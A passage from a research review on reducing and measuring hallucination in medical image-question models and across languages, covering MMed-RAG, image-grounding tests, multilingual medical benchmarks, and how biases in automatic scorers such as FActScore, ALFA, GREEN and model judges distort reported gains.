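Sᵢ is the similarity of the report in position i, and γ is a fixed threshold. Suppose four reports score 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.45, and γ is 0.3. The logarithms of the ratios between consecutive scores are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.51. Only the last exceeds γ, so the system keeps the first three reports and drops the fourth. Because the rule depends only on relative drops, it would keep every report if all were equally irrelevant.

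A model can copy retrieved reports instead of looking at the patient's image. Xia and colleagues showed this on the eye images by replacing each one with a noisy image from a case with a different answer, while still supplying the reports retrieved for the original. In 55% of the cases, the model gave the right answer for the original image, which it had not received. Retrieval also turned 43% of the answers that had been right without it into wrong ones.

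They therefore trained the model further on pairs of better and worse responses, of three kinds:

- The better response is a correct answer given with the proper image and reports. The worse one is the same answer given with the reports and an unrelated, noisy image. This penalises the model for answering from the reports alone.
- Retrieval corrected an error, so the answer with the reports is the better one.
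- Retrieval introduced an error, so the answer without the reports is the better one.

Training reduced the problem but did not solve it. In the swapped-image test, the trained model copied from the reports in 28% of cases, down from 55%. Retrieval made 8% of previously correct answers wrong, down from 43%.

### Results in radiology, eye care and pathology

The next table compares MMed-RAG's accuracy with that of the best of three earlier retrieval methods, and with the highest accuracy LLaVA-Med-1.5 achieved without retrieval using any method of choosing words.

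| Images and question set | Best without retrieval | Best earlier retrieval | MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, IU-Xray | 78.0% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Eyes, Harvard-FairVLMed | 82.5% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Tissue slides, Quilt-1M | 64.7% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Tissue slides, PMC-OA | 59.3% | 61.4% | 64.5% |

MMed-RAG beat the best result without retrieval on every dataset, by 2 to 12 points. Its advantage over earlier retrieval methods was clearest in pathology, at 3 to 4 points, and close to zero on MIMIC-CXR and the eye images. The gains differed greatly between the two chest X-ray datasets, so the kind of image can't be the only thing that affects them.

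Xia and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see which mattered, scoring each version by the average of accuracy and two related measures. On IU-Xray, the original model scored 69.0. Choosing a source by image type raised the score to 77.1, cutting off weak reports raised it to 79.6, and preference training raised it to 85.8. On the eye images, the scores at the same stages were 66.6, 72.7, 75.7 and 87.2. Preference training contributed more than half of the gain on the eye images, so a clinic that copied only the search system would miss much of the benefit.

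The abstract reports an average improvement of 43.8% in factual accuracy. This is the mean of two relative gains over the original model, 18.5% on the yes-or-no questions and 69.1% on writing reports. The report-writing score measures word overlap with the real report, which is weak evidence of accuracy here too, because changing "no fluid" to "fluid" would barely lower the overlap.

Reports from similar patients also contain typical findings, so some of the gain may come from better guesses about a new patient. The swapped-image test detects some of this guessing, but it was run on only one set.

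### Newer methods and tests of whether models look

*HalluCXR* reduced invented findings by having several models vote, giving more weight to the better-calibrated ones or using different rules for different findings. The best version cut them by up to 84.8% without retraining. Voting works when models invent different findings, but it can also discard real ones. If only one model detects a faint fracture, the others can outvote it. *HalluCXR* distinguishes invented findings from missed ones for reasons like this, and a hospital would need both numbers.

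Attention maps show which parts of an image a model focuses on, but not whether those parts support what it writes. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alters the image evidence to check for that support, then corrects statements that lack it. The method reduced hallucination rates in generated reports by more than 11.9% and improved the accuracy of answers to questions.

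Gains like these mean more if the questions require the image, and many do not. Asadi ran four leading models on six widely used sets of image questions without showing them any images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy, and medical sets were among the easiest to answer without images. Repeating a test without the images would be an easy way to check whether a mitigation method has improved more than guessing.

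*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why ordinary training allows this. It measures a model's grounding by how much its answer probabilities change when a different image replaces the original. A model that gives "pneumonia" a 90% probability for both images has a grounding of zero. If the images in the training data add little to what the question already reveals, such a model makes almost as few errors in training as one that uses the image, so training doesn't favor either one. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. When the image is missing, the model fills it in from the question and tends to add something noteworthy, which in medicine often means a disease.

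Including the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten domains in that work. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, though this count is generous because one lucky guess among the five is enough. The proposed remedy is to train models to decline when the image is absent. This would prevent answers about scans that failed to upload, but it would not by itself make a model examine the scans it receives.

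*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) offers a wider set of checks, with 1,000 question pairs covering CT, MRI, chest X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides. Some questions are ordinary, while others don't match the type of image, assume a finding that isn't there, or suggest a false answer. A model that points out these problems is more likely to have used the image.

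### Images and other languages together

A patient or doctor may need help with a medical image in a language other than English, so both the language and the use of images differ from English text questions. WorldMedQA-V, from 2024, was an early test of models on such questions. It has 568 exam questions with images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, in the original languages and in English, and it compares models' accuracy with and without the images. This separates the effects of language and images on accuracy, but the test doesn't include a method for reducing hallucination, so it can't show whether such a method helps.

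Later collections have mostly used the same design. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 1,534 questions from Korean medical licensing exams, with 2,043 images. Reasoning versions of models scored up to 20 points higher than the ordinary versions, while extra medical training gave inconsistent gains. All the models did worse on questions with several images. The reasoning result is the closest this test comes to evaluating a way to reduce hallucination, but it compares separately trained models. The test also has no English version, so it can't show whether reasoning helps as much in Korean as in English.

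*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) concludes that models underuse the image in Polish questions too. It also lists newer resources for Indonesian radiology, blood diseases and wound care. *EuropeMedQA Study Protocol* (Causio, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned set of European exam questions that combines several languages with images. These projects measure how well models answer, but none appears to test whether a method for improving factuality still helps when both the language and the type of input change.

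The nearest exception is *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025), which applies retrieval to questions about photographs of wounds. Each case has the same query in English and Chinese, with expert answers in both. Scoring the system with and without retrieval in each language would show how much retrieval helps in English and in Chinese for the same wounds. The test set has only 93 cases, so this comparison could detect only a large difference between the languages.

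SLAKE, one of the datasets on which VIHD outperformed plain semantic entropy, contains medical image questions in both English and Chinese. Researchers could use it to test the same detector or decoding method in both languages, with and without the images, and would not need to collect new scans.

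## The tools that decide what counts as a hallucination

To compare a method's effect on SLAKE's English and Chinese questions, researchers would first have to decide which answers are false in each language. Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so many studies use software that compares each answer with a reference answer, a document or an encyclopedia. Like the methods they evaluate, these tools are built for a particular language, field and type of input. If a tool is less accurate in Chinese, a method can look less effective in Chinese than it is.

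### How false alarms shrink a gain

Suppose a method cuts false answers from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 in both English and Bengali. An automatic scorer catches 90% of the false answers in both languages, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the true answers in English and 30% in Bengali.

| Invented example | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| False answers before and after | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 |
| Answers flagged before | 39 | 54 |
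| Answers flagged after | 22 | 42 |
| Apparent gain in points | 17 | 12 |
| Apparent gain as a share of flagged answers | 44% | 22% |

Before the method is applied, the scorer flags 36 of the 40 false Bengali answers and 18 of the 60 true ones. Afterwards, it flags 18 of the 20 false answers and 24 of the 80 true ones. A researcher relying on these flags would report that the method lost half of its relative benefit in Bengali, although it worked equally well in Bengali and English.

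In general,

apparent gain = (d − f) × actual gain

where d is the share of false answers that the scorer flags and f is the share of true answers that it flags. For Bengali, this gives (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12. Researchers who have people check a sample in each language can estimate d and f, then divide the apparent gain by the difference to recover the actual one. With 100 true answers, they could estimate a false-alarm rate of 30% to within about 9 points. The correction fails if the method itself changes the scorer's error rates, for example by making answers longer.

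Scoring errors also distort tests of hallucination detectors. If 40% of answers are false and the scorer's mistakes are random, a detector that perfectly separated true answers from false ones would appear to have an AUROC of 0.93 in English and 0.79 in Bengali.

### Matching words

The simplest tools count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. "Take 50 mg daily" shares three of its four words with "Take 5 mg daily", so a tenfold overdose scores 75%. A correct answer is more likely to score low in languages such as Basque and Turkish, where words take many endings, because it may contain few of the exact word forms in the reference.

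A stricter rule is to check whether the model's answer contains the whole reference answer. The probe experiments in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* used this rule for questions about capitals, countries and official languages. Datta and colleagues had a person check 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers for each language and question set. The table shows how often the person's verdicts matched the rule's results.

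| Language | Capitals | Countries | Official languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| German | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Hindi | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Bengali | 82% | 96% | 78% |
| Urdu | 80% | 94% | 96% |

The averages, 95% in English and 88% in the other languages, don't show that the errors mostly ran in opposite directions. In English, the rule tended to accept wrong answers. When asked for the capital of Houghton County, the model wrongly named Hancock, but its answer repeated the county's name and so matched the reference, "Houghton". In the other languages, the rule mostly rejected right answers because of spelling. One Bengali answer correctly named Kingstown but spelled it slightly differently from the reference.

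The labelling errors exaggerate the gap between the languages. On questions about capitals, the model scored 86% in English and 37% in Bengali. If every labelling error ran in the usual direction, its real accuracy would be about 76% and 55%, and the gap would be 21 points instead of 49. That is an extreme case based on small samples, and it still leaves a gap. The same labels were used to train and test the probes, so the probes' AUROC in Bengali may also be too low.

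### Comparing meanings

Other tools try to compare what two texts mean. BLEURT, a small model that rates how similar an answer is to a reference, was trained mainly on English. When Alansari and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between English and Arabic, they rejected BLEURT because earlier research had found it performs poorly on Arabic. They also considered it too superficial for questions about common misconceptions. A true answer to such a question can have nearly the same wording as a false one, as in "Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis."

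An entailment model, like those in the self-reflection and semantic entropy experiments, is better suited to that problem because it can detect when two similar sentences contradict each other. Developers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled.

*UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grouped answers about medical images with DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, a general English entailment model, and used only the English questions from SLAKE. Repeating the test in Chinese would require a different entailment model, so a change in the results could come from that model instead of the detector.

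Datta and colleagues faced this problem when they used semantic entropy in five languages. They measured the similarity of answers with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and grouped those that scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose with the help of native speakers. But similarity is a looser test than entailment. "The left wrist is broken" and "The right wrist is broken" are likely to score as similar, though they contradict each other. The looser grouping may partly explain why semantic entropy did worse than the probes.

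### Checking claims against Wikipedia

A long answer can be partly true, so a single verdict on the whole of it loses information. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits the answer into short claims and checks each one against a source, usually Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A biography with ten claims, eight of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 0.8. One with five claims, four of them supported, gets the same score but has half as many supported claims. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar scores in English and several other languages, but gave more correct facts in English. A method could therefore raise the score by making the model write less.

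To use the measure in nine languages, Shafayat and colleagues translated each biography into English and checked it against English Wikipedia. They tested this by taking English biographies that people had already fact-checked, translating them into the other eight languages and scoring them the same way. In every language, the scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 to 0.84.

On average, however, the process scored the English texts 1.4 points too high and the Chinese versions 4.0 points too low. A Chinese biography would look about 5 points less accurate than an English one with identical content. The sample was apparently only 44 biographies, so the size of this bias is uncertain. Text that a model writes directly in Chinese may also be harder to translate than text that was first written in English.

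Checking claims against Wikipedia in the user's language avoids some translation, but many language editions leave out a lot of facts. Suppose eight of a model's ten claims about a Bengali novelist are true, but the Bengali article mentions only half of the true ones. The model scores 0.4 instead of 0.8. The missing facts also halve the measured benefit of a method for reducing hallucination. If the method makes nine claims true, the score rises on average by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

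Shafayat and colleagues measured this effect with 157 people whose biographies humans had scored. They translated each language's Wikipedia articles into English and used them as the source. The error was close to zero with English Wikipedia, somewhat larger with French, Spanish and German, and larger still with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. It was smaller when the articles were longer. Combining the Asian-language Wikipedias reduced the error to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and combining all the non-English ones brought it close to zero. Combining languages can't help when someone, such as a local politician, has only one short article in one language.

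English Wikipedia also has gaps. Shafayat and colleagues found that models were more accurate about leaders from North America and Europe, whatever language the models wrote in. Some of that difference could arise because English Wikipedia has longer articles about those leaders.

The software that checks the claims may also vary in quality from language to language. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) compares FActScore across languages on the assumption that its checking model works equally well in all of them. It concedes that this assumption "is not accurate in practice" and proposes a set of human-checked answers as a remedy.

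### Marking the false words in 14 languages

For Mu-SHROOM, a competition at the SemEval-2025 workshop, people labelled the hallucinated words in answers to general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. The 43 teams that entered had to identify those words. Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025), in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined two approaches. One used GPT-4o to split answers into claims, translate them into English and check them against English Wikipedia. The other used a small model trained on labelled answers, which consulted no source. In most languages, the small model did better than the fact-checker.

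The main score is the amount of text that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the amount that either marked. If the annotators mark four words and the system marks six, with three words in common, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. The combined system scored 0.63 in French, 0.52 in English and Basque, and 0.37 in Spanish.

The scores don't show that the system works as well in Basque as in English, because they also depend on how much of the text is hallucinated. If annotators mark half of the text, a system that marks every word scores 0.5, but if they mark a fifth, it scores 0.2. In Chinese, marking every word scored slightly higher than the combined system. The annotators also often disagreed about which words to mark, so the human labels are uncertain too.

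### GREEN and ALFA: scoring answers about images

Answers about medical images need their own scorers. GREEN is a language model trained on radiology reports. It compares a generated report with a real one and looks for six kinds of error:

- a finding that isn't in the real report
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the real report doesn't make
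- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The last two make little sense for a question about a single tissue slide.

Liao and colleagues propose a more general scorer, ALFA. It uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to split the reference answer into facts and the model's answer into claims. It then sorts the claims into matched, hallucinated and extraneous ones, and reports each group as a share of all n claims:

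matched = m/n, hallucinated = h/n, extraneous = e/n

Suppose the reference for a chest X-ray is "Fluid around the left lung, normal heart", and the model answers "There is fluid in the chest, on the left. The heart is enlarged. A pacemaker is present. The bones look thin." Of the five claims in this answer, two match the reference (the fluid and its side), one contradicts it (the enlarged heart), and two are about things it doesn't mention (the pacemaker and the bones). The hallucinated share is the one contradicted claim out of five, or 20%. If DeepSeek-V3 counted "fluid on the left" as a single claim, that share would rise to 25%, even though the answer was the same.

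Liao and colleagues compared GREEN with ALFA, a scorer they designed, by checking each one's verdicts by hand on 100 answers about radiology images and 100 about tissue slides. GREEN's accuracy fell from 93% on radiology images to 76% on tissue slides, a drop too large to be chance, while ALFA's fell from 99% to 93%. The article doesn't say that medical experts did the checking, so these figures aren't evidence that either scorer agrees with experts.

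A less obvious weakness of ALFA is that its definitions of hallucinated and extraneous claims overlap. Liao and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and an extraneous claim as one that adds information the reference doesn't mention. A pacemaker that the reference doesn't mention could fit either definition. ALFA compares only texts, so it can't check whether the X-ray shows a pacemaker.

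The choice matters a great deal on Path-VQA, the set of questions about tissue slides.

| Model | Matched | Hallucinated | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 6% | 61% | 32% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 8% | 61% | 32% |

MedGemma appears to hallucinate much less than the other two models, but its advantage would almost disappear if extraneous claims counted as hallucinations, with rates of 90%, 93% and 92%. A method that turned contradictions into unverifiable additions would also appear to reduce hallucination, because the additions wouldn't be counted.

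### Model judges and trained classifiers

A model judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then gives a verdict. It can recognise a paraphrase or an unusual spelling, which makes it attractive for languages where word matching fails. Alansari and colleagues used GPT-4o, with separate English and Arabic instructions. To check it, a bilingual annotator labelled 180 answers without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 91.1%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect.)

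The article gives no separate agreement figure for Arabic, but 120 of the 180 answers were in Arabic, so even if all 16 disagreements were among them, agreement would be 87%. That is good, but it may not be enough where true answers are rare. On HalluScore, GPT-4o seems to have labelled only nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers as true. Mislabelling just 5% of the false answers would produce about ten wrong "true" labels, so all nine could be mistakes.

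The results also depend on the judge's instructions. In this study, "I don't know" always counted as correct, but in the comparison of chatbots in English and Chinese it counted as an error. A method that made a model say "I don't know" more often would look better in the first study and worse in the second.

Models are also worse at recognising errors in some languages than in others. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The error changed a name, changed a relation such as the order of events, or added an unsupported statement. Fourteen models then had to identify which kind of error it was. These are the results for four of them on question answering.

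| Model | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 56.7% |

All four scored 7 to 9 points lower in Hindi than in English. Added statements were the hardest to identify. In summaries, GPT-4o recognised 67.6% of them in English and 59.8% in Hindi. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors.

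The test is easier than real judging in one way, because the prompt gave the models the correct text beside the altered one and made clear that there was an error. It therefore doesn't measure how often they flag correct text as wrong. Human annotators also agreed less in Hindi, with a kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.83 in English, so the models may have done worse in Hindi partly because the examples were less clear-cut.

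Researchers can train a small classifier for each language instead of prompting a large model. Thoresen and Smart did this in MultiWikiQHalluA, which compares hallucination rates in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. They had GPT-5-mini insert errors into correct answers and record the changes, then trained the classifiers to find the altered tokens. The classifiers labelled about 90% of tokens correctly on such altered answers in both Danish and German. The article gives no equivalent figures for English and Icelandic, whose hallucination rates differed most.

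Such tools can be unpredictable. With another base model, EuroBERT, the F1 score for finding unsupported tokens was 0.82 in Danish but only 0.48 in German, although German has far more training text.

Tokenisation can add false alarms even when a classifier is equally accurate in two languages. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, would flag at least one token in about 5% of correct five-token answers, but in 14% of correct 15-token answers. Thoresen and Smart warn that extra tokens could inflate the share of tokens flagged. The share of answers with at least one flagged token seems more vulnerable, because each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

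### The results most exposed to scoring errors

Scores for free-text answers in low-resource languages are the most vulnerable to grading errors, especially when only a model has graded them. CURE-MED's 35-point gain in the lowest tier of languages is probably too large to be a scoring error, but errors by the grader, GPT-4o, may account for part of the remaining gap between the lowest and highest tiers. Errors by a model grader may also partly explain the lower factual scores for Indian-language questions about cataract surgery.

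The Icelandic hallucination rates depend on a classifier with no published accuracy figures for Icelandic. Datta and colleagues' main finding, that accuracy falls much more than detection does, depends on a matching rule that overstates the fall in accuracy.

Results based on word overlap, such as those for MMed-Llama 3's explanations and MMed-RAG's written reports, could be wrong in either direction.

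For images, VIHD's results depend on GREEN, but all three of VIHD's question sets were in radiology, where GREEN is most reliable. A similar result on tissue slides would be much less trustworthy.

The retrieval results in Basque and Kazakh are less exposed to errors in the scoring tools because the questions were multiple choice, so scoring only required checking the chosen letter. The tests of CCL-XCoT on Singaporean culture and of semantic entropy on the Aachen scans are also less exposed because people judged the answers.
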